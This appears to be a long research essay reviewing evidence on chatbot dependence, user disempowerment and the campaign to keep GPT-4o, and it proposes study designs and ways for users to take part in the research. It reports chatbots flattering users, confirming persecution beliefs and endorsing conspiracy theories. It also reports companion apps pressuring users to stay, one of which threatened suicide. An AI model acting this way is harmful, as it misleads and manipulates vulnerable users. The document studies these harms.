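People sometimes judge a conversation differently once they have acted on it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. The team calls a person "disempowered" in a situation if she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values.

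The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone believes or does afterwards. An automated system rated each conversation on whether it could distort the user's view of reality, replace her moral judgement with the model's, or leave the model to make a decision that depended on her values. No person read the raw conversations. In one pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and appeared to send them word for word. In another, the model confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them.

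Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rating system may have misjudged some conversations, and because severe cases are so rare, even a small error rate could skew these figures.

Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The raters were Claude users who chose to give feedback, so they may not be typical, but the pattern matches the experiments on sycophancy. The researchers add that people may simply like handing over some decisions.

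The team also found users who regretted the result. Some had sent messages that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others had adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that the model supported. Regret is especially useful evidence because it lets researchers conclude that something went wrong without overruling the user. But a transcript shows regret only if the user returns to the chatbot and mentions it, so this evidence misses people who were pleased with the outcome or never wrote again.

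A developer could fill this gap by asking a random sample of users to rate the same conversation twice, once when it ends and again a month later. If devoted users' ratings fell no more than other users' did, the claim that devoted users approve of things they will regret would be much weaker.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial on dependence. They gave participants ChatGPT accounts to use for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have daily conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject.

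*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither assignment significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did consistently worse on these measures, whichever version they had.

Critics of chatbots tend to remember the second result, but the researchers did not randomise how long people used ChatGPT. Long conversations may have crowded out friends, or people may have used the chatbot more because their month was going badly. Both probably happened, and this trial can't separate the two effects.

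*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial. Anyone who found the chatbot upsetting or dull had a reason to drop out. The team first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so the trial missed any change in the first few days.

They also reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users once the analysis adjusted for time spent. This result is less reliable than the finding of no significant effect, because adjusting for time spent undoes some of the randomisation. The version a person gets can affect how long she talks, so voice and text users with equal hours may be different kinds of people.

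On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less. Campaigners could cite the drop in loneliness and critics the drop in socialising, but the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because it had no group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, point out that the changes may reflect trends in the whole population. They also identify the model as GPT-4o, which makes the trial especially relevant to the dispute, although it took place before the sycophantic update of April 2025.

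Alongside the trial, Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than three million real ChatGPT conversations. They concentrated on heavy users of its voice mode. Even among about 6,000 of these users, most conversations contained little or no sign of emotional involvement. In the most involved tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users' conversations stayed about as emotional or became less so, but a small group's became more emotional.

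The team also received 4,076 survey responses from heavy and ordinary voice users. Heavy users were only slightly more likely than ordinary users to call ChatGPT a friend, and only a minority of each group did.

An average can therefore miss harm to the devoted users the dispute is about. If one user in a hundred were losing friends because of ChatGPT, a trial of 981 people would include about ten of them, spread over nine combinations of mode and topic, which is too few to affect any result. The trial is good evidence that a few minutes a day with an engaging voice does little to most people, but it doesn't settle whether devoted users are harmed.

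### Wanting without benefit

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can make people want to keep using it without doing them any good. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

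The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern they could add to or subtract from a model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding it made the model joke, express emotions, talk about its "life" and show interest in the user as a friend would, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They prepared five versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, from very distant to very friendly, and randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of them. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

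In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people with friendly versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points, and this gap grew. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, so wanting and liking did diverge, but only slightly.

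The friendly versions did not measurably improve health. The difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in loneliness and social connection was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These narrow intervals make a sizeable average benefit or harm from a friendly personality unlikely, at least over four weeks. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a friendly version, but this effect also faded.

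Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a distant one, one more would show signs of "dependency formation". If the conversations were also personal, the figure was one in 11. They borrowed this measure from epidemiology, where it is called the number needed to harm, but the name is misleading here. They counted people as dependent if their sadness at the end of conversations rose while their liking for the model fell, whether or not they had lost sleep, work or friends. The increase in sadness came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the model, and mild regret at the end of a month's routine would look the same.

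The figure of one in 23 is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers tested only for an increase. A test for change in either direction would have put the result right at the usual threshold for significance. The evidence for the figure of one in 11 is stronger.

Unexpectedly, people who discussed their feelings for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were doing no worse than people who had talked to the model once. Perhaps discussing politics helped a little and discussing feelings did nothing. People were not randomly assigned to the one-conversation group, so the comparison with that group is only suggestive.

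The trial counts against the #keep4o campaigners, but it isn't decisive. It found that a product feature increased attachment without improving average wellbeing. But the participants were a cross-section of the public, talking for a few minutes to a model they hadn't chosen. None had spent a year using it to organise their thoughts, the benefit many campaigners describe. The trial also compared friendly chatbots with distant ones, so it can't show whether either is better than no chatbot.

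### Companion apps and loneliness

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or, as a control, playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. People with poor mental health or few social ties did not report larger effects on their social lives than other participants.

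A month later, 14 of 65 people in the Replika group (22%) said they had kept using the app, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) who had kept playing the games. Replika was less habit-forming for these participants. Continued use is also a poor sign of harm, since by that measure the games would look more harmful than Replika.

With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least nearly half a standard deviation, which is many times larger than the effects Kirk and colleagues could rule out. The trial is evidence against Replika having a dramatic effect, good or bad, within three weeks.

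One result makes it unclear how far to trust users' own accounts. Users who found Replika more humanlike gave it more credit for improving their relationships, but they did not score higher on a separate questionnaire about their social health. Either the questionnaire missed a real improvement or they credited Replika with one that hadn't happened.

Other research has found benefits. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person, and more than watching videos. They also found reductions each day for a week. In an early trial, the therapy chatbot Woebot reduced symptoms of depression in young adults. Woebot followed a therapeutic programme, so the trial doesn't show that general conversation with a chatbot has the same effect.

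These results are compatible with the longer trials. A conversation, like a good film, can make someone less lonely that evening but just as lonely a month later. A devoted user who says talking to the model comforts her is probably right, and the comfort may be worth having even if nothing else in her life improves. The claim that it has made her less lonely in general needs separate evidence.

People can also grow more attached to a chatbot without it replacing their relationships with other people. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Mohit Chandra and colleagues, who randomly assigned some of 149 participants to talk to a chatbot about personal matters every day. Those participants became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more.

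Some companion apps behave much worse than anything these trials tested. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed users to stay, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online, so the interviews can't show how often this happens. They do show that a user may fail to leave because the product pressures her. A researcher whose questionnaire records only her failed attempts to stop would attribute them to her rather than to that pressure.

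### What the dependence trials have left out

Trials have shown that a chatbot's personality can increase attachment within a month. None has shown that this attachment makes people lose sleep, money or friends, and none could have found out whether it does. The trials lasted three to five weeks, which is too short to detect dependence that takes at least three months to establish. For good ethical and practical reasons, researchers also mostly recruited people with no particular bond to the model, while the dispute is about people who already have one.

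Giving more people a chatbot for longer would help, but it would be slow, and hard to justify if the researchers expected harm. They could instead offer a random half of heavy users help with cutting down, such as a daily limit they set themselves, and follow both halves for six months. Some would decline, but the two halves would still be comparable because the offer was made at random. If the half with the offer used the model less and also slept more or saw more of their friends, heavy use had probably been harming them. If they used it less and became lonelier, the campaigners would have their best evidence so far.

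### Whether newer models lost their empathy

The campaigners also claim that GPT-4o's successors are cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations in which a user describes problems such as bereavement, panic attacks or thoughts of suicide. Each model answered the same ten messages from each conversation five times, producing 2,100 answers in total. An automated system based on a language model then scored the answers from 1 to 10 on empathy and five other qualities.

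| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences on the other two measures were not. Some individual conversations showed larger gaps than the averages. When a child gradually disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored as low as 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o was better at avoiding unsafe advice, scoring 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64. The crisis result fits OpenAI's claim that newer models handle emergencies better, but the company has not publicised the result on advice.

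Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy, but they didn't ask any users, so their evidence doesn't establish this. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room to detect differences. A language model scoring empathy may also give high marks to stock phrases of sympathy that a person would find hollow. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so a more attentive reply couldn't change what the user said next. The study also tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, through the API, whereas most campaigners were comparing GPT-4o with whatever replaced it in ChatGPT.

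The study is evidence against one version of the complaint, that newer models no longer acknowledge people's feelings. It can't show whether users find the newer models colder. Testing that would require users to try the models without being told which is which.

### A blind test from research on hypersensitivity

Doctors faced a similar question about people who say that electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and other devices make them ill. Sufferers report headaches, tiredness and burning skin, and some rearrange their lives to avoid exposure. The illness, called electromagnetic hypersensitivity, is contested, and researchers could test the sufferers' explanation directly.

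In *Are some people sensitive to mobile phone signals?* (2006), James Rubin and colleagues recruited 60 people who reported such sensitivity and 60 who did not. Each person had three 50-minute sessions beside a device that gave out a mobile phone signal, a different kind of radio signal or nothing. Neither the participants nor the staff running the session knew which. The sensitive participants got headaches, but these were no worse with a signal than without one. When the phone signal was on, 60% of them believed a signal was present, and when there was none, 63% did.

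A later review by Rubin's group covered 46 blind experiments with 1,175 people and found no reliable evidence that sufferers could detect the fields or that the fields caused their symptoms. The symptoms were real, and expecting exposure seems to be enough to cause them. Some sufferers objected that the laboratory had used the wrong frequency or that their reactions take longer to appear. These objections are fair for any one experiment but become less convincing as the experiments accumulate.

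This design takes people's distress as given and tests only what causes it. An AI version could recruit people who say newer models don't help them the way GPT-4o did. Each person would spend several weeks using GPT-4o and several using a newer model instructed to copy its style, in random order, through an app that hid the model's name. Every evening they would guess which model they were using and record their mood, their sleep and what they had got done.

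| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| People do better with GPT-4o even on days when they guess wrongly | The model has something that its replacement lacks |
| People do better whenever they believe they have GPT-4o | The distress is real, but it comes from believing that the model has gone |
| People can tell the models apart but do equally well with both | They have a preference, and losing the model doesn't otherwise set them back |

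Guessing correctly would prove less than it would have for mobile phones, because a chatbot's answers contain clues of style that a radio signal lacks. Someone might recognise GPT-4o by the phrases it often uses. Researchers would also have to allow for luck. A person who guesses at random has about a 2% chance of identifying the right model in at least 15 of 20 comparisons, so if 200 participants all guessed, about four would seem able to tell the models apart.

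The test could also help explain why many people in the campaign's survey said they had lost support because they worried about being switched to another model. If worry alone causes this loss, OpenAI could help by telling people clearly when it switches models, even if it kept switching them.

Outsiders can run this experiment only until API access to GPT-4o ends in January 2027, after which only OpenAI could run it. The API version is also not quite the model that people used in ChatGPT.

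### Separating the condition from the rejection

The second design comes from a dispute over whether transgender identity is a mental disorder, as the World Health Organization used to classify it. Transgender people often suffer distress and have trouble at school or work, which seemed to support the classification. But they also face a great deal of hostility, which could cause the same problems.

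Rebeca Robles and colleagues (2016), in *Removing transgender identity from the classification of mental disorders*, interviewed 250 transgender adults at a clinic in Mexico City about their adolescence, when 83% had felt distress related to their gender identity, 76% had experienced rejection and 63% violence. Rejection and violence predicted distress and problems at home, at school and among friends, while measures of gender incongruence itself, such as having wanted to change one's body, predicted almost none of these. The WHO's current classification no longer lists gender incongruence among mental disorders.

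The study had limits. People who were unhappy as teenagers may remember more rejection, and because everyone in the sample was transgender, the researchers could compare degrees of incongruence but could not compare people with and without it. It was still strong evidence against the view that distress is simply part of being transgender.

Devoted users also claim that much of their trouble comes from mockery and from being told they are ill. Researchers could test this by following a random sample of users, attached and unattached, for six months. They would record how attached each person is, whether others have ridiculed her for it, and whether she keeps quiet because she expects ridicule. Cheng Yu, the restaurant owner, had told nobody about her companion, so nobody had mocked her for it, but she may well have feared mockery. The researchers would then look at distress separately from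 losses of sleep, money and friends, and note whether any distress began only when a company withdrew a model.

If attached users with accepting friends were as well off as unattached users, and only those who faced ridicule were worse off, the campaigners would be largely right. If attached users lost sleep and friends even when nobody disapproved, the critics would be largely right. Researchers would also need to establish the order of events, because a woman whose friends mock her chatbot may have started cancelling plans with them before the mockery began.

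A developer could go further and run an experiment, since it already decides how its model replies to users who say they prefer it to people. The model could tell some of these users, chosen at random, that it can't replace human relationships, and ask the others how they have been sleeping and whom they have seen. If the first reply left users more ashamed than the second did, and no more likely to call a friend, the attempt to prevent harm would be causing some of it.

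## Giving users a part in the research

Devoted users and their critics could each dismiss an experiment if the other side had designed it. A developer can make the results harder to dismiss by involving both sides before anyone collects data. There are two useful precedents in medicine. AIDS activists changed how researchers test drugs, and people with arthritis changed what researchers measure. But neither group denied being ill, so a developer working with people who reject a label needs extra safeguards.

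### How AIDS activists changed drug trials

In the mid-1980s, American AIDS activists campaigned for faster approval of experimental drugs. They later turned to the trials themselves, partly because faster approval helped little when there were so few drugs to approve. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they taught themselves the science. Mark Harrington, who wrote film scripts and had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to learn. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for members of the protest group ACT UP. A virologist recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the errors in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but that Harrington later became an important contributor.

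The activists' strongest argument was that rules meant to keep the data clean were making it less reliable. Researchers wanted to compare similar patients, so they excluded people who had taken certain drugs. Terry Sutton, who feared going blind from an infection, couldn't join a trial because he had already taken a different drug for it. Some patients lied to get into trials, and others secretly took forbidden medicines once they were in.

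Some medical researchers already favoured trials that resembled ordinary treatment, and the activists sided with them. Trials began to admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines. Activists also won voting seats on the National Institutes of Health committees that oversee AIDS drug development.

They won these changes through leverage as well as argument. More than 1,000 people demonstrated at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988, and researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules. Devoted users of GPT-4o have less leverage, because OpenAI can study its own records without their help. But those records don't show whether a user has stopped seeing her friends, so the company needs her to answer honestly about that.

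The activists' success also divided them. Those who sat on committees grew closer to the researchers, and others accused them of losing touch with the people they claimed to represent, which contributed to splits in several cities. The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, and one woman said later that she had represented activists, not people with AIDS. Some came to favour the strict trials they had criticised, because they wanted firm evidence about drugs of doubtful benefit.

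Epstein writes in *Impure Science* (1996) that everyone involved revised their claims over time. The same could happen with chatbots. A campaigner who learns how to study dependence might conclude that some users are dependent, and her former allies might then say that OpenAI had won her over.

### How fatigue became an outcome in arthritis trials

Researchers held the first OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology) conference in 1992. According to *The COMET Handbook*, the organisers had noticed that European and North American trials of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis used different outcomes, which made their results very hard to combine. They agreed on seven core outcomes, including pain, swollen joints and disability. Fatigue was not one of them, and Kirwan and Hewlett (2007) point out that it wasn't even among the many outcomes the meetings considered.

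Patients first took part in 2002. When someone mentioned fatigue, a delegate replied that everybody gets tired. A patient jumped up to say that her fatigue was nothing like tiredness and left her completely wiped out. Some doctors later admitted they had never thought of fatigue as a problem in arthritis until patients described it.

This testimony put fatigue on the agenda, but the conference still wanted evidence that researchers could measure it. *Patient Perspective* (Kirwan, Minnock and colleagues, 2007) describes a later workshop where 80 people, 20 of them patients, examined the evidence. Researchers had used 23 fatigue scales, six of which had adequate support. Several studies showed that scores changed when patients received treatment.

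In one test, researchers tried to predict changes in patients' fatigue from changes in pain, swollen joints and the other outcomes, to see whether measuring fatigue added any information. An almost perfect prediction would have weakened the patients' case, because measuring fatigue would have added nothing. So would a complete failure, because fatigue might then not have been part of the disease.

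Some of the variation in each measure could not be predicted from the others. Fatigue accounted for 13% to 27% of the total of this unique variation across three data sets, about as much as the established outcomes did. The 13% figure is probably the best estimate because it came from by far the largest set, with 1,043 patients. However, random error is also unpredictable, so an unreliable scale can seem more informative than it is.

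At the final session, 89% of voters agreed that trials should measure fatigue whenever possible. Kirwan and de Wit (2011), in *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT*, report that researchers now measure it widely. They also say patients needed help to contribute, including training, clear information and support during the conference. Some professionals felt reluctant to criticise patients, or found that they slowed technical discussions.

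The patients could tell the researchers that fatigue mattered to them, and the researchers could check whether a scale measured it. Workshop participants left open whether "fatigue" was the best word, and a developer should be equally willing to reconsider the word "dependence".

### A procedure that either side could lose

A developer could work with both devoted users and people who say a chatbot harmed them in the following way:

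1. Recruit a panel with equal numbers of contented users, people who stopped using the model by choice, and people who say it harmed them. Most should come from a random sample of users, and all should have votes.
2. Agree on which outcomes matter, including benefits.
3. Write down which results would count against each side, and have both sides sign the document before the study begins.
4. Let users challenge the wording of questions, and test the alternatives.
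5. Ask a researcher who believes in the harm and one who doubts it to run the study together. Someone with no stake in the result should hold the data.
6. Publish the results whatever they are, along with any dissent.
7. Set a date on which the definition expires unless a new review renews it.

A seat on a panel gives users little influence if others have already made the important decisions. *Practical guidance for engaging patients in health research* describes a better arrangement, used to update the core outcomes for psoriatic arthritis. Five patients belonged to the working group, another sat on its steering group, and focus groups in seven countries gathered the views of many more.

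Users' power over wording needs a limit. If a questionnaire asks people whether they "neglect real relationships" because of a model, a user could fairly object that "neglect" assumes the answer and suggest asking how often she saw her friends last week. But she shouldn't be able to remove the question about friends because the answer might embarrass the campaign, and OpenAI shouldn't be able to remove it either.

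When a user objects to the wording of a question, researchers can test that objection too. They could give half of a pilot group the original question and the other half a version that addresses the objection, then compare the answers with what participants' friends report. If answers to the new version match the friends' reports better, the user has improved the study.

Psychologists call a study run jointly by opponents an adversarial collaboration. The opponents often still disagree afterwards, but readers can compare their explanations with their earlier predictions. A signed list of predictions, like PACE's published protocol, would make it obvious if either side later changed its standard.

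### Testing whether GPT-4o displaces human contact

Critics say that GPT-4o replaces friends and family, while the campaign's survey suggests it brings people closer to them. A recent experiment makes the critics' claim more plausible for chatbots in general. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after resuming AI use.

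The effect on loneliness was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.03), and participants knew which group they were in. Still, 84.4% of them used AI mostly for productivity, and some said they had asked other people for help when they went without it. A chatbot may therefore reduce human contact even when users aren't attached to it. A definition of harm that relies on measuring emotional attachment would miss these users.

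To test GPT-4o itself, OpenAI could restore it for a study. It would invite 1,000 people chosen at random from those who were still selecting the model in January 2026. A random 500 would get GPT-4o back for six months, and the rest would get it for the next six. Everyone could keep using newer models. Many of these users want GPT-4o as badly as some AIDS patients wanted experimental drugs, so the promise of later access would give the second group a reason to stay in the study and follow the rules.

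The main outcome would be hours spent each week with other people. Users on the panel would probably find problems with this measure before the study began. Someone who rarely leaves home may see her friends by video, so the researchers should also record calls. Someone else may be avoiding an abusive relative, and seeing less of him is no loss. Participants could therefore list at the start the people they want to keep in touch with. A participant's friends would stay on her list even if she later lost interest in them.

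Participants would know whether they had GPT-4o, and some might exaggerate their social lives to help the campaign. The researchers should therefore also ask two people on each participant's list how often they had been in touch with the participant. Nobody with a history of psychosis or mania should receive the model, and an independent clinician should be able to withdraw it from anyone who becomes unwell. The study therefore couldn't show whether GPT-4o is safe for the people at greatest risk.

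Suppose both sides agree that losing two hours of contact a week would matter, 400 people in each group finish the study, and weekly contact hours have a standard deviation of eight. The 95% confidence interval would then extend about 1.1 hours either side of the estimated difference. The critics' claim would stand if the interval excluded zero and included a loss of two hours or more, and would fail if the interval excluded a loss that large.

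| Average change with GPT-4o | 95% interval | What both sides would have agreed it means |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 hours less contact | 1.2 to 3.4 hours less | GPT-4o displaces human contact |
| 0.4 hours less contact | 1.5 hours less to 0.7 more | Any displacement is too small to matter |
| 1.5 hours more contact | 0.4 to 2.6 hours more | GPT-4o increases human contact, as the campaign says |
| 1.0 hour less contact | 2.1 hours less to 0.1 more | The study hasn't settled the question |

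With these numbers, the study would reach the right conclusion about 94% of the time, whether GPT-4o took two hours a week away from people or made no difference.

The panel should also agree on a second outcome that would reveal serious losses among a few people, such as the share of participants whose contact falls by at least half. If that happened to 10% of people without GPT-4o and 17% of people with it, the study would have about an 83% chance of detecting the difference.

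The study could also test the idea of emotional reliance by measuring each person's attachment at the start and checking whether it predicted who lost contact after getting the model back. If strongly attached people lost no more contact than anyone else, OpenAI should stop treating attachment as a sign of this harm. If they lost much more, the campaigners would have to accept attachment as a warning sign, even if most attached people were fine.

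### What developers do now

OpenAI consults a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. It also has an advisory council, whose role includes helping to "define what healthy interactions with AI should look like", according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Devoted users would want a similar power, but the members OpenAI lists are researchers and health specialists, and none is there to represent users. The company says it remains responsible for its decisions.

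Developers also consult the public, usually about how a model should behave:

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposed and voted on principles for a model |
| Meta's community forum, 2023 | More than 1,000 people in four countries | Discussed how chatbots should behave |
| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise, 2025 | More than 1,000 people from several countries | Judged answers to contentious questions |
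| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 1,250 professionals | Told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work |

These exercises can change a product. Anthropic took a principle about disability rights from its 2023 exercise and added it to the rules for Claude 3. That is a good precedent for people who say they use a model as an accessibility aid. But a sample of the general public will include very few devoted users, and people who only answer an interviewer's questions don't get a vote.

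In the newest effort, OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed experts to build a test of how models handle mental health conversations. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), the company's announcement, also has a section on users' perspectives. Those perspectives could improve the test, but no developer appears to have given devoted users a vote on when reliance becomes harmful.

Bye and Kuhlmann propose several ways to give users more power. Companies would keep a public register of changes to their models, with the evidence for each one, and let outsiders audit them. Users could challenge a restriction on their own use, and the company would have to explain its reasons instead of repeating its policy. This would have helped when ChatGPT began switching models, because users could have asked for the evidence that justified it.

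Bye and Kuhlmann also want the people most harmed by current designs to help set the defaults. They mainly mean people hurt by restrictions, such as neurodivergent users. But people harmed by flattering models also belong in that group, and they would probably choose different defaults, so the result would be predictable if only one of the two groups took part.

### How participation fails

A company can invite people to speak and then ignore them, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether this has happened. One example is OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's advisory council unanimously objected when the company briefed it on the plan in January 2026. Members warned that AI erotica could encourage unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI later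 delayed the feature after its advisers objected but was still considering it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. The advisers seem to have had some influence, though they could not veto the plan.

The clearest sign that a panel of users has only a token role is that the definition of harm doesn't change after they join. The developer should publish the drafts from before and after, with its reasons for rejecting any suggestions. If it accepted only changes of tone, the users probably had little influence.

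The loudest group can also take over. Epstein describes a 1992 conference on Lyme disease whose organisers rejected several talks, then put them back in the programme at the last minute because patients' support groups demanded it. One member of the programme committee complained that nobody had consulted him. The talks might have deserved a place, but the organisers had no new evidence for changing their decision. A developer can check whether pressure is changing decisions in its own panel without new evidence. It can also put the panel's main questions to a random sample of users. If 90% of the panel but only 20% of the sample wants a warning removed, the panel doesn't represent users in general.

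Funders can capture a group less visibly. In 2018 a US Senate report found that five opioid manufacturers had given nearly $9 million to 14 outside groups, including patient organisations, and that many of the groups had promoted views favourable to opioids. An AI company could similarly fund an association of satisfied users, and lawyers suing the company could fund one for injured users.

Panel members should disclose their funding, but a better test of a group's independence is whether it ever asks for something that would cost its funder money. The #keep4o campaign doesn't look like a front for OpenAI, because it wants the company to publish the model's weights, which OpenAI has shown no wish to do. The campaign's independence doesn't make its claims about health more accurate.

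Hostility towards researchers may be the hardest failure to repair, because people who leave a field seldom come back. Some researchers who studied ME/CFS said that abuse drove them out, though the tribunal that released the PACE data thought the university had greatly exaggerated the threat from activists. A developer should treat threats, and messages about a researcher's family or appearance, as harassment, but not persistent requests for data. It is also a bad sign if junior researchers ask to leave their names off a paper, or if panel members will disagree with their own side only in private. Secret ballots would protect those members, and a moderator could pass on criticism of the study without the abuse.

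## Acting while the harm is still disputed

A developer can't wait for all these studies, because people are already using its models. Leaving a model alone may let harm continue, but changing or removing it can also hurt people. A developer should have stronger evidence for steps that could do more damage.

Experiments show that sycophantic replies distort how people judge their own quarrels, which is enough to justify changing the replies. But no trial has shown that attachment to GPT-4o made anyone lose sleep, money or friends. A developer that suspects it did should start with mild, easily reversed steps.

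### From a new default to withdrawal

| Step | Whom it protects | Whom it burdens | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the default model less sycophantic | Everyone, including people who don't notice flattery | People who liked the old replies | Experiments on the replies |
| Offer settings for tone | People whom the default doesn't suit | Almost nobody | Little, if no setting reduces accuracy |
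| Show reminders | People who lose track of time | Heavy users who are fine | Some sign that reminders work and don't shame people |
| Reroute sensitive conversations | People in a crisis | People whom the system flags by mistake | Known error rates, and better outcomes after a switch |
| Give notice and a transition period | Attached users, and people whose work relies on the model | The developer, and anyone the old model is still harming | Little, unless the harm is acute |
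| Withdraw the model | People whom milder steps fail to protect | Everyone the model helps | A comparison that shows serious harm remaining after milder steps |

Changing the model's default behavior has the best support. A developer can train a model to stop giving way on facts or endorsing bad conduct, without deciding which users are dependent. The developer can keep the model's warm style, because warmth had no significant effect of its own in the experiments on quarrels.

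Even an improvement can upset people. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 302 users of AI companions to imagine an update. Mourning scores were 14 out of 100 for people who imagined no change, 21 for those whose companion understood language better, and 40 for those whose companion could also love hundreds of other users at once. Imagined grief may differ from real grief, but a developer shouldn't assume that users will welcome a more capable model.

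Letting users choose how warm or chatty a model is takes little effort and accommodates different preferences, but it doesn't protect someone who picks the most flattering option. A developer could offer these settings while making sure that none of them leads the model to approve a wrong sum.

A reminder that a user has been chatting for three hours may tell her something she had missed, but most users already know that the chatbot is not human, and an attached user may hear that reminder as a rebuke. A developer could show reminders to a random half of users and check whether they stop earlier or sleep better than the rest. OpenAI has also planned a voluntary measure that lets an adult name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify if the user seems to need support. This burdens only people who sign up, though some of those most at risk never will.

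Rerouting can help in an emergency, but most of the people flagged for a rare problem won't have it, and some campaigners say they lost support because of worry about being rerouted. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a narrower approach the company has since developed, in which ChatGPT uses short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger only when there is a serious safety concern. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance. In difficult test cases where the signs emerged over several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39% on the default model.

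The company also checked for side effects and found no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the notes and without them. Every intervention should have a check like this. The notes are still risky because some contain mistakes (they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy), and a mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat a crime novelist as dangerous.

How much notice developers should give before withdrawing a model depends on the danger. OpenAI was right to withdraw the sycophantic update of April 2025 within days, but it had less reason to hurry when it removed GPT-4o itself, which people had used for over a year. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, recommends gradual rollouts, clear schedules and a short period when both models are available. He argues that once people are attached to a model, even a safety update can feel like losing a companion, so developers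 should plan for this early. In his sample of 150 posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-4o's first removal, 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones showed attachment, but the sample can't show whether an overlap would have calmed anyone.

### What happens when a company takes a companion away

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject", and users didn't know why or how long it would last. In late March the company restored the feature for users who had joined before February.

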